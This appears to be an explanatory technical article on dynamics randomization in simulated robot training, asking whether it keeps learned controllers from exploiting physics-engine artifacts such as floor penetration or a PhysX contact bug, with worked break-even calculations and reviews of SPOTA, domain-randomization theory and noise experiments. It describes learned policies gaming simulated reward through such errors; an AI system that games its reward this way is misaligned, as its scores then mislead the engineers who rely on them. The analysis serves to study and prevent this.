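# Does dynamics randomization stop policies from relying on simulator artifacts?

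## Simulator artifacts, exploits and randomized training

Dynamics randomization is a method of training robot controllers in simulation. Before each practice run, the training program draws new values for physical quantities such as friction, mass and delay, so the controller never trains for long in any one version of the simulated world. Engineers use the method mainly to get controllers that keep working on a real machine. They often also hope it will stop controllers from exploiting simulator errors that no real robot could use. A controller can achieve one of these goals without the other. It may do well on the robot while part of its simulated score still depends on an error, or it may exploit no errors and still fail on the robot for other reasons.

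### How simulated training rewards errors

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as repeated trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. In robotics it produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps the robot's observations, such as joint angles and body tilt, to actions. A physics engine such as MuJoCo, PhysX or Bullet simulates the results of those actions in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step it adds up the forces, checks which bodies touch, computes the contact forces and updates the bodies' motion. When the episode ends, the program adds up the reward to get the return. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high return more likely, and the process repeats.

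Nothing in that loop refers to the real world, so the policy learns to avoid engine errors that lower its return and to trigger those that raise it. Even if the errors were as likely to help the robot as to hurt it, the policy would tend to rely on the helpful ones. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as finding the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues credit an earlier version of this idea to Koos and colleagues, who hypothesized in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena.

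The standard example is a simulated walker that stamps its foot into the floor. The foot moves some millimetres between time steps, and because the engine checks for contact only at each step, the foot can be below the floor before the engine registers a collision. The engine then pushes the foot up, with a force that depends on the depth of the overlap and how quickly the engine removes it. The foot can therefore leave the floor with more energy than it had on landing, and a walker that learns to stamp at the right moment gains extra propulsion. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a median overlap of 21.5 mm in one faulty PhysX scene. If the engine clears an overlap of that size within a single 4 ms step, the exit speed is about 5.4 metres per second.

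*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts an experiment by Cheney and colleagues in which an evolutionary algorithm designed soft robots out of small cells. To save computation, the simulator took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm evolved robots with only a few cells, and the time steps became so large that the lowest cells sank into the ground undetected. The corrective force then made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along. The researchers patched the system by adding damping at ground contacts, raising the minimum body size and changing the time-step rule. This algorithm searched over bodies as well as controllers, but policies trained with reinforcement learning can also exploit simulator errors. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*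 (2021) describes legged policies that perform well in simulation by using hard impacts, which exploit the simulated contact model and lead to poor performance on the real system.

A **simulator artifact** is a behaviour of the simulated physics that the real system does not have and that stems from a bug, an approximation or a missing effect. An **exploit** is a behaviour of the policy whose high simulated return depends on an artifact. In the example, the push from the floor is the artifact and the stamping gait is the exploit. An artifact can occur without an exploit, for instance if a robot occasionally sank into the floor but gained nothing by it.

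### Wrong values, missing physics and bugs

Simulators differ from reality in several ways, and randomization does not bear on all of them equally.

The simplest mismatch between a simulator and reality is a wrong parameter value, such as a floor friction of 0.8 in the simulator when the real floor has 0.5. Some real floor could have a friction of 0.8, and entering the right number fixes the error. A policy that slips on the real floor because of this error has trained for a different floor, but it has not used an artifact in the sense above.

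When a simulator omits a physical effect, it has no parameter for that effect to correct. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the battery as an example. Battery voltage drops under load, which lowers the maximum torque the motors can deliver, but simulators rarely model this. A simulated robot can therefore perform a series of violent accelerations at full strength, which the real robot cannot. Removing the discrepancy requires adding a battery model to the simulator.

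Approximations belong with missing effects, since the engine's designers leave out exact physics on purpose. They usually do this when modeling contact. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), the exact laws of contact and friction lead to nonconvex problems, so many engines solve a softened version that always has a unique solution. This produces predictable artifacts, such as sliding contacts that lift off or grasped objects that slowly slip. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), which compares the models in common engines, concludes that some of these approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. Dividing time into discrete steps, which lets the foot sink, is another such approximation.

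Zhou and colleagues traced one simulator bug in detail. In simulated tests where a robot arm places a can in a basket, the can sometimes shot out again at several metres per second. The cause was the distance calculation in PhysX 5.3.1, which discards very small triangles as degenerate. Small pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below the size threshold, so the engine calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between bodies that were not touching. The solver then corrected this false overlap in a single step, which threw the can out. When the researchers reran the calculation on 20 of these false contacts with the smaller threshold from the next PhysX version, all 20 disappeared.

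### Randomizing the dynamics

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines domain randomization as training on a family of simulators, with one sampled at the start of each episode. The simulators may differ in appearance (textures, lighting) as well as in physics. Dynamics randomization varies the physics.

1. The engineer chooses which parameters to vary and gives each a **range**, the set of values it may take.
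2. At the start of an episode the program samples one value for every parameter. The resulting set of values is a **draw**.
3. The program holds the draw fixed until the episode ends, while the policy acts and collects reward.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy on a batch of episodes, and so on many draws at once.

Written out, with ξ for a draw and p for the distribution over draws, the policy π no longer maximizes its return J(π, ξ) in one simulator but the average

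$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, \xi)\,].$$

The randomization ranges can be wide. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) taught a Fetch robot arm to push a puck while varying the mass of each arm link from a quarter of its default to four times it, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. They sampled such quantities on a logarithmic scale, so that half the default was as likely as double. The policy does not receive the sampled values as input, but if it keeps a memory of past observations, it can roughly infer them and adjust.

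Muratore and colleagues call keeping the randomized parameters fixed within an episode the most common practice, and admit that it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. The practical reasons are good enough. In their example of a stack of cubes, if the program changed the cubes' sizes at every time step, the cubes would lose contact or intersect, and the stack would move with nothing pushing it. Some quantities, such as sensor noise and the exact timing of actions, do change within an episode.

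Friction, mass and damping, which are usually among the randomized parameters, each affect the simulated motion differently. The largest sideways force a contact can carry before it slips is the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. When the sampled coefficient is low, a walker's foot slides back as it pushes off. When it is high, the foot grips, and can catch on the floor when it should have skimmed it. A heavier leg accelerates less under a given force, so it swings more slowly under the same motor command, and at equal speed it lands with more momentum. Damping resists a joint's motion more strongly as the joint moves faster. High damping makes the limb lag behind its target, and too little lets it overshoot and oscillate.

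Delay means that an action computed for one state takes effect in a slightly later one. A policy that corrects errors quickly may then correct an error that has already gone, and make the robot wobble. Peng and colleagues simulated delay by adding a random wait to the normal 40 ms between actions. The average wait was itself drawn at random from between 1 and 8 ms. In 8 ms, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 8 mm.

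Adversarial training replaces random variation with disturbances chosen by a second learner. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In RARL, an adversary applies forces to the robot and earns reward when the policy performing the task, called the protagonist, does badly. The two train in alternation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) contrasts this approach with randomization: the adversary usually disturbs the robot with forces or altered actions, while randomization alters parameters.

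### Which artifacts a range can reach

An artifact is **parameter-dependent** if exploiting it increases return at some values in the randomized range but not at others. It is **shared** if exploiting it increases return at every value, because no randomized parameter affects it. Whether a policy gives up a parameter-dependent exploit depends on the exploit's average effect on return across the sampled values.

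Cheney's vibrating robots may have used an artifact that depended on a simulator parameter. More damping at the ground was part of the fix, so randomizing that damping over a wide enough range might have produced only some draws in which vibration moved the robot along. But the researchers made three changes together, and the anecdote doesn't show which one mattered.

The PhysX bug is an example of a shared artifact. Zhou and colleagues simulated the can in its basket at 300 different resting poses, with no robot present. The engine threw the can in 91% of poses at the default mass of 10 g and in 90% at 100 g. The heavier can left at 6.9 metres per second, compared with 8.8 for the lighter one, so mass affected the speed of the throw but hardly changed its frequency. When they capped the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies at 0.1 metres per second, it did not throw the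 can in any pose. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out a subtler case in MuJoCo, where the depth to which a resting object sinks into its support does not depend on the object's mass, so randomizing mass will not vary it.

What counts as "shared" therefore depends on which parameters are randomized. The throw is shared when mass is randomized, but it would become parameter-dependent if someone randomized the separation speed. Hardly anyone randomizes a solver's internal settings by default, because the standard list consists of quantities that a real robot has. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls randomization within one engine "structurally limited" because the contact solver, the time integrator and the actuator model stay the same in every draw.

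Randomization can also introduce new artifacts. Muratore and colleagues warn that low masses quickly lead to stiff equations, which an engine's ordinary integrator may handle badly. A mass range that includes very light bodies may therefore cause instabilities in some draws that the default simulator never had.

### Three tests of reliance

The most direct way to find out whether a policy relies on an artifact is to remove the artifact, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how far the return falls. Zhou and colleagues show how to do this, although their policies had not learned to exploit anything. They recorded every motor command of an episode and replayed it exactly, except that around the moment of the artifact they limited the speed at which the engine could eject the object. For one policy, 19 successful episodes contained an artifact, and 10 of them failed on replay. Those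 10 successes depended on the artifact (a can thrown out of the basket sometimes lands back in it). But 21 of the 40 failures that contained an artifact became successes, so on balance the artifacts lowered the policy's success rate. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

That control matters because removing an artifact crudely can also change the task. When the researchers kept the limit on throughout new episodes, success in one basket task fell from 90% to 50%. Only two of the 20 original episodes had contained an artifact, so it would be a serious mistake to attribute that drop to reliance on artifacts. Replay is also limited, because the recorded commands cannot respond to the altered physics, even if the policy itself would have recovered. Running the policy again in a repaired engine avoids this problem. In this test,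 success rose from 89 to 98 of 100 episodes, whereas it would have fallen if the policy had depended on the bug.

A weaker test is inspection, in which a researcher watches the behaviour, or logs contacts and energies, and looks for the exploit. Sometimes it is obvious. In *Midas* (2022), policies that had learned to put a peg in a hole in the Bullet engine often succeeded with the peg passing visibly through the wall of the container, whereas policies trained in a simulator that forbids intersections did not do this. Often it is much less clear. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) reports frequent unusual motions among simulated tag players and can only suggest that some may be effective exploits of the contact model rather than poor play. Video may also miss an artifact, since the PhysX one lasts a single physics step and falls between two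 camera frames. Seeing an artifact does not establish how much of the return depends on it; nine of the 19 successes above survived the artifact's removal.

Running the policy on a robot is the weakest of the three, though it matters most to anyone who wants a working robot. It measures the **reality gap**, which here means the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real system. (Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments.) A robot differs from the simulator in many ways besides lacking its artifacts, and any of them can make a policy fail even if it exploits no artifacts. Motors respond late and have dead zones, firmware filters commands, and messages arrive late or not at all. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds perception, since a policy trained with exact object positions must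 rely on a camera's noisy estimates. Muratore and colleagues mention a simpler failure, in which the simulator underestimates friction and the policy's commands are too weak to get the real robot moving.

In the Fetch arm study, success on the robot fell from 89% to below 30% when Peng and colleagues left out either the random timing or the sensor noise during training. They attributed the drop to latency and noise, a reasonable explanation that involves no exploit, so failure on a robot does not by itself show that a policy relied on a simulator artifact. Success on a robot shows that the task can be done without the artifact, but the policy may still have exploited it in simulation. For example, a walker whose stamping gait gains a little speed from the simulated floor may still walk well on a real one, only more slowly.

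## When randomization makes an exploit unprofitable

Randomized training scores a policy π only by J(π), its return averaged over the draws ξ, so whether an exploit survives is a question about averages. Write π_e for a policy that uses the artifact and π_h for an honest one, meaning a policy that does the task by means that would also work on the robot. The exploit pays if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[\,J(\pi_e, \xi) - J(\pi_h, \xi)\,] > 0.$$

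In draws that contain the artifact, a policy that exploits it earns more reward than one that doesn't. In other draws it usually earns less, because it makes the same odd movements without any benefit. Randomization discourages the exploit only if those losses outweigh the gains.

### The break-even share of draws

Suppose an honest walking gait returns 100 in every draw. A stamping gait, which takes extra energy from the simulated floor, returns 150 where the artifact is present and 20 where it is absent, because there the walker soon falls over. Let p now stand for a single number, the share of draws that contain the artifact. The stamping gait averages

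$$150p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 130p,$$

which exceeds 100 when p is greater than 80/130, or about 0.62. If half the draws contain the artifact, stamping averages 85 and the honest gait wins. If seven in ten do, stamping averages 111 and wins, although the walker falls in three simulated worlds out of ten. On a robot, whose floor has no such artifact, the same gait returns 20.

More generally, let g be what the exploit gains over honest behaviour where the artifact is present (here 50) and l what it loses where the artifact is absent (here 80). The exploit pays when

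$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}.$$

Whether an exploit beats the honest gait at a given p depends only on the ratio of its loss to its gain, so a small exploit can survive randomization that eliminates a large one. A milder stamp might return 115 with the artifact and 95 without it. It gains 15 or loses 5 relative to the honest gait, so its average return is higher once p exceeds 0.25. At p = 0.5 it averages 105, more than either the honest gait or the violent stamp, so randomization has replaced a crude exploit with a subtle one. A hardware trial would probably not reveal the milder stamp, because the robot loses only five points by using it.

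The share p depends on the sampling distribution as well as the range, so reporting only the range isn't enough to tell which gait wins. Suppose the artifact appears when floor damping is below 5, in arbitrary units, and the range runs from 0.1 to 10. Uniform sampling puts 49% of draws below 5, and the gait that doesn't use the artifact wins. Logarithmic sampling, which Peng and colleagues used for quantities such as mass, puts 85% of draws below 5, and stamping wins with an average of 130.

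The inequality ranks two policies, but training may not find the better one. A walker that already stamps may have to pass through gaits worse than stamping before it reaches one that doesn't exploit the simulator, and a learning algorithm that makes small improvements can get stuck on the way. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that model-free reinforcement learning, which treats the simulator as a black box, cannot guarantee the best solution.

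### Objectives that weight the bad draws

At p = 0.95, training on the average return still favors stamping, which scores 143.5. An engineer can instead train on the mean return over the worst tenth of draws (a form of conditional value at risk) or on the single worst draw. The honest gait scores 100 on all three objectives. The stamping gait scores as follows.

| Share of draws with the artifact (p) | Mean of all draws | Mean of the worst tenth | Worst draw |
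|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 111 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 143.5 | 85 | 20 |
| 0.97 | 146.1 | 111 | 20 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

At p = 0.95, half of the worst tenth consists of draws without the artifact, which return 20, and the other half of draws with it, which return 150. Their mean is 85, so the exploit loses. At p = 0.97 only three draws in a hundred lack the artifact, the other seven in the tail pull the mean up to 111, and the exploit wins again. For a tail containing a fraction α of the draws, the exploit loses when

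$$1 - p > \alpha \, \frac{g}{g + l}.$$

With α = 0.1, the break-even share rises from 0.62 to about 0.96. Setting α to 1 gives the condition for the ordinary mean, and shrinking α towards zero gives the worst case, which rules out stamping at any p below 1.

The worst-case objective has two drawbacks. First, the rare artifact-free draw can't count against the exploit until training encounters it, and at p = 0.95 a set of 30 random draws contains no such draw about 21% of the time. Some algorithms search for bad draws or disturbances instead of waiting for them. The second, more basic drawback is that the numbers 150 and 20 don't show whether an artifact is involved. A fast run that works on floors with good grip but ends in a fall on slippery ones could produce the same numbers through real physics. A worst-case objective would reject that run as well as the stamp, even if the robot will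 only ever walk on rubber matting, where the run is a good policy.

Muratore and colleagues saw a mild version of this trade-off in simulation when they compared several training methods. One of these, EPOpt, trains on the draws where the policy performs worst. Its policies did better in hard conditions, such as low friction, but somewhat worse near the standard parameter values.

At p = 1 the stamping gait returns 150 in every draw, so its mean, tail and worst case are all 150. No weighting of the draws makes the exploit unprofitable, because it beats honest behaviour in each of them. This is the case of an artifact shared by all draws, such as the can-throwing bug in PhysX when only the can's mass varies. The engineer has to repair the simulator instead, randomize a parameter that switches the artifact off in some draws, penalize the behaviour in the reward (for example, hard foot impacts),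 or add data from the robot.

### Policies that can tell the draws apart

So far the policy has had to behave the same way everywhere. A memory policy can do better. It may stamp once at the start of an episode, register how the floor responds, and then stamp or walk accordingly. If this costs c points of return per episode, the policy averages

$$150p + 100(1-p) - c = 100 + 50p - c.$$

At p = 0.5, the expected return with memory is 125 − c, compared with 100 for honest walking and 85 for constant stamping. Randomization would therefore remove the exploit if the policy had no memory, but a policy with memory keeps it for any c below 25 and stamps only where stamping returns more than walking.

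Tail and worst-case objectives still penalize testing for the artifact, but only slightly. In a draw without the artifact, the honest gait returns 100 and the memory policy returns 100 − c, where c is the return lost by testing. Sometimes ordinary walking already reveals how the floor behaves, so c is zero. The two policies then have the same worst case, and a worst-case objective gives no reason to prefer the honest one.

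On the robot, this policy finds no artifact and walks, returning 100 − c, so it counts as a successful transfer. But if a researcher repaired the simulated floor and ran the policy again, its return in the draws that used to contain the artifact would fall by 50 points, about a third. When a policy has memory, a successful robot trial is therefore especially weak evidence that it doesn't rely on simulator artifacts.

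Memory protects the robot only if training includes enough draws without the artifact. Checking first gains 80(1 − p) points per episode over constant stamping, before subtracting the points lost to the test. At p = 0.95 the gain is 4 points. At p = 0.99 it is 0.8, so a test that loses a full point lowers the return. At p = 1 checking gains nothing, so the policy stamps when it runs on the robot, as it did in training, and returns 20. The example also assumes that the policy identifies the floor correctly. A real floor may resemble none of the draws, and the robot will fall if the policy mistakes that floor for one with the artifact.

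### Overfitting to a finite set of draws

The reasoning above assumes that training covers the whole distribution of draws. A real training run uses only a sample, which may by chance contain the artifact more often than the full distribution does. Muratore and colleagues analyse this problem as **simulation optimization bias**. The idea comes from operations research, where Hobbs and Hepenstal showed in 1989 that optimizing with uncertain coefficients gives results that are too optimistic on average.

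Let the program sample n draws and average a policy's return over them:

$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \xi_i).$$

The bias is the difference between the best score that can be had on such a sample, averaged over all the samples one might have taken, and the best score that can be had on the full distribution:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_{\pi} J(\pi).$$

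This bias is never negative. Let π* be the best policy on the full distribution. On any sample, the highest-scoring policy does at least as well as π*. Averaged over samples, π* scores exactly its true value, so the highest-scoring policies average at least that much (a case of Jensen's inequality). Part of a winning policy's advantage on its own sample is luck, so its score there tends to overstate how well it would do on the full distribution.

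The bias also cannot grow as draws are added. Leaving out each of n + 1 draws in turn gives n + 1 sets of n draws, and a policy's average score over all the draws equals the average of its scores on these sets. A single policy chosen for all n + 1 draws cannot score higher, on average across the sets, than the best policy for each set. So the expected best score on n + 1 draws is at most the expected best score on n, while the second term of the formula does not change.

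In the walking example, the bias falls quickly as the number of draws increases. At p = 0.5, the honest gait is the best policy without memory, and the true optimum is 100. With a single draw, the optimizer reports 150 if the artifact is present and 100 if it is absent. Each happens half the time, so the average report is 125 and the bias is 25. The bias is 12.5 with two draws and about 2.8 with ten. With ten draws, the optimizer still picks stamping in 17% of samples, those in which at least seven draws contain the artifact. With a hundred draws, the bias is about 0.02 and the optimizer picks stamping about 1% of the time.

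Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a catapult. A person lands on Mars or on Venus, without knowing which, and is about to be shot straight up by a spring. The only choice is how far to extend the spring, and the aim is to fly as low as possible on average. The height is

$$h = \frac{k(\theta - x)^2}{2mg},$$

where θ is the chosen extension, k the spring's stiffness, x its pre-extension, m the mass and g the gravity. On Mars x is 0.5 m, on Venus it is 1.5 m, and Venus comes up 70% of the time. Someone who knew the planet could set θ equal to x and stay on the ground. Someone who doesn't know has to compromise.

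An optimizer given only one draw, from Venus, sets the spring to 1.5 m and predicts zero height. On Mars, that setting throws the paper's 1 kg passenger 135 m into the air. With the paper's values, the lowest average height any setting can achieve is about 30 m. After 30 draws, the optimizer's predicted height is on average about 0.91 m below that minimum. This gap, the simulation optimization bias, is here roughly 27 m divided by the number of draws, so 300 draws would reduce it to about 9 cm.

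### What the bias leaves out

The paper introduces the bias to explain how optimizers exploit simulator errors, and its abstract describes the resulting behaviour as potentially damaging to the robot. But both terms in the formula for the bias are returns in simulation, so the formula doesn't measure performance on the real system.

The walking example at p = 1 shows the omission. Every draw contains the artifact, so the best score is 150 on any sample and on the full distribution. The bias is therefore exactly zero at every n, but the robot scores 20. At p = 0.95, the bias shrinks towards zero as the number of draws grows, and training settles on the stamping policy (again assuming policies without memory). More draws give a better estimate of the average, so when an exploit has the highest true average, they make training more likely to select it.

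The bias therefore measures overfitting to a particular handful of draws. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey added noise to simulated sensors and motors for a related reason, to keep controllers from depending on small details. Training now usually takes a new draw for every episode and runs a great many episodes, so this kind of overfitting is probably a smaller danger than an error common to all the draws, which taking more draws does not remove.

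### The SPOTA stopping rule

Muratore and colleagues turned the idea into a training procedure that works in rounds, Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA). Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would require the best policy over infinitely many draws. SPOTA instead estimates a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how far a given policy falls short of the best one.

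1. The program samples a set of draws (five in the first round) and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It samples a new set of draws and trains a reference policy on those, starting from the candidate. It does this 20 times, with new draws each time.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference on the reference's own training draws, with the same starting states and the same sensor noise, and records how much better the reference does.
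4. From these differences it computes an upper limit on the average shortfall, with approximately 95% confidence.
5. If the limit is below a threshold that the engineer has set, training stops and the candidate is ready for the robot. Otherwise the program increases the number of draws and trains a new candidate.

The comparison deliberately favors the references, since each was trained on the draws used for the test. If the candidate still scores nearly as well, its score did not depend much on which draws it was trained on. Sometimes a reference does worse than the candidate even on its own draws because its training got stuck. The program then substitutes another reference that did better on that draw or counts the difference as zero.

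SPOTA requires extra computation because each round trains 21 policies to produce one. It uses only the candidate's draws to train the policy that will run on the robot.

The researchers tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines. The Ball-Balancer is a plate that two motors tilt to bring a ball to its centre, and the Cart-Pole is a cart that moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. They varied masses, lengths, friction, motor constants, delays and other parameters. Training stopped at an estimated shortfall of 46.4 on the Ball-Balancer, against a threshold of 50, and 55.1 on the Cart-Pole, against a threshold of 60. Each task gives at most one point per time step, over up to 2,000 steps for the Ball-Balancer and 2,500 for the Cart-Pole.

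They then ran the policies on the hardware with no further training. On the Ball-Balancer, each policy ran 40 times for four seconds, five times from each of eight starting positions. On the Cart-Pole, each ran ten times for eight seconds, after a separate controller had swung the pole up. The policies trained with randomization, using SPOTA or EPOpt, succeeded in most cases. Policies trained only on the standard parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two trials on the Ball-Balancer and in every trial on the Cart-Pole.

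That large difference supports randomization as a way to get a working robot. It is weaker evidence about the stopping rule, because EPOpt has no such rule and also transferred, and it is almost no evidence about exploits. Both simulators integrate equations of motion written for the particular machine, so the policies had no general-purpose contact solver to exploit. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the failures on the Ball-Balancer came from a wrong value for viscous friction, which would be an ordinary parameter error, but they did not test this. On the Cart-Pole, all the policies, randomized or not, lost more performance between simulation and hardware. The researchers blame effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear that drives the cart. None of the randomized simulations included a worn gear, so SPOTA's confidence limit did not account for it.

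SPOTA assumes that the randomization distribution covers the target system. The SPOTA paper acknowledges that nobody can guarantee this when the target is a real machine.

### Guarantees that place the robot inside the range

The mathematical results on randomization rest on the same assumption. The best known are in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, where Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which is the real one. Randomized training is then a latent Markov decision process, in which the policy has to act without knowing which world it is in. They assume that training finds the policy with memory that performs best on average across all M worlds. They then compare its performance in the real world with that of the best policy for the real world.

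In their core argument, they suppose that someone can describe a policy that falls short of the best by at most C in each of the M worlds. The trained policy has the highest average, so its total shortfall across the worlds is at most MC. No policy beats the best one for a given world, so a shortfall cannot be negative, and the trained policy's shortfall in any single world, including the real one, is also at most MC.

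The walking example shows why memory matters so much. Suppose there are 20 worlds, 19 with the artifact and one without it, and the one without it is the robot. The honest gait falls short by 50 in each of the 19 worlds, because stamping would have returned 150 there. C is then 50, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of 1,000, which is too loose to be useful. The best policy without memory is constant stamping, which falls short by 80 on the robot. If the policy can instead test the floor, and doing so loses two points in every world, C is 2 and the trained policy can fall short by at most 40 on the robot. This rules out constant stamping but still allows stamping in the 19 worlds where it returns more.

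Chen and colleagues go on to work out how small C can be when a policy has to identify its world by acting in it. For episodes of H steps, the shortfall is at most of the order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)},$$

where D is the longest time, on average, that it takes to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the policy can identify its world quickly, and the loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. The researchers also prove that no policy can avoid a loss of order √(DMH) in the worst case.

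These results describe growth rates, and they guarantee little at realistic sizes. If we set the unstated constant to one and ignore D and the logarithm, the bound for 100 worlds is 1,000√H. That is larger than H, the worst possible loss, until an episode exceeds a million steps, which would take a robot that acts 50 times a second more than five hours. The assumption about D is also hard for a walking robot to meet, because one that falls and cannot get up never reaches the other states again. Chen and colleagues show that without a limit on D, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.

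In practice, randomization ranges are continuous, so the chance of sampling the robot's exact parameters is zero. For this case, the bound holds only if the policy gets similar returns in similar worlds near the real one, and its main term is divided by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If one draw in a hundred is close, the term is a hundred times as large as it would be if every draw were close. As with the break-even share, the range has to produce worlds like the robot's often, not just include them.

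These theorems assume that "the real world is in the set," which requires one draw whose entire dynamics, including contact, match the robot's. This is stricter than the laboratory sense, in which an engineer may say that a friction range of 0.3 to 1.2 covers reality because friction on the real floor measures 0.6. A shared artifact occurs in every draw and never on the robot, so no draw could match the robot if there were one, and the theorems therefore exclude shared artifacts by assumption.

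More recent theory offers a better way to choose the randomization range. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, by Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, fits the distribution of simulator parameters to recorded motions of the real system by maximum likelihood, choosing the distribution that makes the recorded transitions most probable. The paper proves that as recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution converges to a single point at the true parameters. The proof still assumes that the true system belongs to the simulator family, and it requires recordings that are informative about every parameter.

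Both conditions matter for exploits. If the recordings leave some parameters undetermined, the fit converges only to a set of distributions that explain the data equally well. Recordings of a robot walking normally contain no violent stamping, so they may contain little information about the parameters that determine whether stamping increases reward. If the true system lies outside the family, the fit converges to whatever distribution explains the data best, and the artifact may be present throughout that distribution. Narrowing the range around a simulator with the wrong physics can even raise p by removing unrealistic draws in which the exploit happened to fail.

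*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning under changed dynamics, describes the purpose of domain randomization as making the real world fall within the training support. It also mentions a 2025 proof by Fujinami and colleagues that, for linear systems, randomization makes the best possible use of data in the limit of large samples. Linear systems respond in proportion to their inputs, but a foot striking the floor does not, so the proof does not cover the contacts where many exploits arise.

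### Safety guarantees and real data

*SPiDR* (2025) treats safety as a limit on a quantity such as the number of collisions, and points out that meeting the limit on average over the draws does not guarantee meeting it on the real system. A policy can meet the average limit by being harmless in most draws, even if it is dangerous in a few. SPiDR therefore adds a penalty. According to Tangri and Calliess's *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), the penalty grows as the randomized models' predictions of what will happen next differ more, and the resulting guarantee holds relative to the assumed set of models.

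Disagreement between the models is a sensible warning sign for a parameter-dependent artifact. If the floor throws the foot upward in some draws but not in others, the models' predictions diverge and the penalty rises. But when an artifact is shared across all draws, the models all predict the same impossible push, so the penalty for using it is zero.

Tangri and Calliess drop the premise about the range. They say that domain randomization offers no safety guarantee at deployment, and their method, Dejavu, tests each finished policy against data from the real system. Dejavu requires a policy that already runs safely on that system. The engineer records that policy's behaviour and reweights each recording by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. From the reweighted costs, Dejavu computes an upper limit on the new policy's cost in reality, and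 the new policy may run only if this limit is below the permitted cost. The guarantee holds however bad the simulator is, but with a bad simulator, passing the test takes more real data.

This method comes closest to what an engineer worried about exploits would want, since a stamping gait that makes the real robot fall has a high real cost wherever it was trained. But it can judge only behaviour that the old policy sometimes shows. If the new policy favours actions that the old one almost never took, the weights become very large and may exceed the known limit that the proof assumes. The method then cuts them off and can underestimate the cost. A gait learned from a simulator error is likely to favour such actions. Tangri and Calliess advise keeping the new policy close to the old one during training, which makes the assumption more likely to hold and leaves less room for strange gaits.

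## Experiments with noise in evolutionary robotics

The oldest controlled tests of whether random variation removes exploits come from evolutionary robotics, which trains controllers by artificial evolution. A program scores a population of controllers in simulation, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The score, called fitness, has the same role as return in reinforcement learning, so both methods favour exploits for the same reason.

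In 1992 Rodney Brooks said that programs which worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. In the same year, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey proposed giving the simulator more noise than the real robot has, to blur the simulator's errors. A controller that could cope with the extra noise might cope with the errors too.

### Three levels of noise on a Khepera

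Three years later, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this proposal on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real sensors and wheels behaved, fitted a mathematical model to the measurements, and evolved small neural networks for two tasks. The first was to drive fast and straight around a 50 cm arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The second was to find its way to a desk lamp.

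For each task they ran evolution five times with no noise in the simulator, five times with noise at the level they had measured on the robot, and five times with noise of twice that standard deviation. They then loaded the 30 resulting controllers onto the robot. Each controller received two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were as follows.

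| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Light: quality | Light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Noise at the measured level gave the best match on both tasks. Doubling the noise gave about as poor a match as using none. The average match over the two tasks was 5.9 without noise, 7.9 with measured noise and 6.1 with double noise.

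These numbers call for some caution because each group had only five controllers, the researchers scored them subjectively, and the groups' scores overlap. One light seeker evolved without noise got an 8 for match, while two evolved with measured noise got a 6. A good match also did not guarantee success at the task, since the only controller to get a 10 for match got a 5 for quality.

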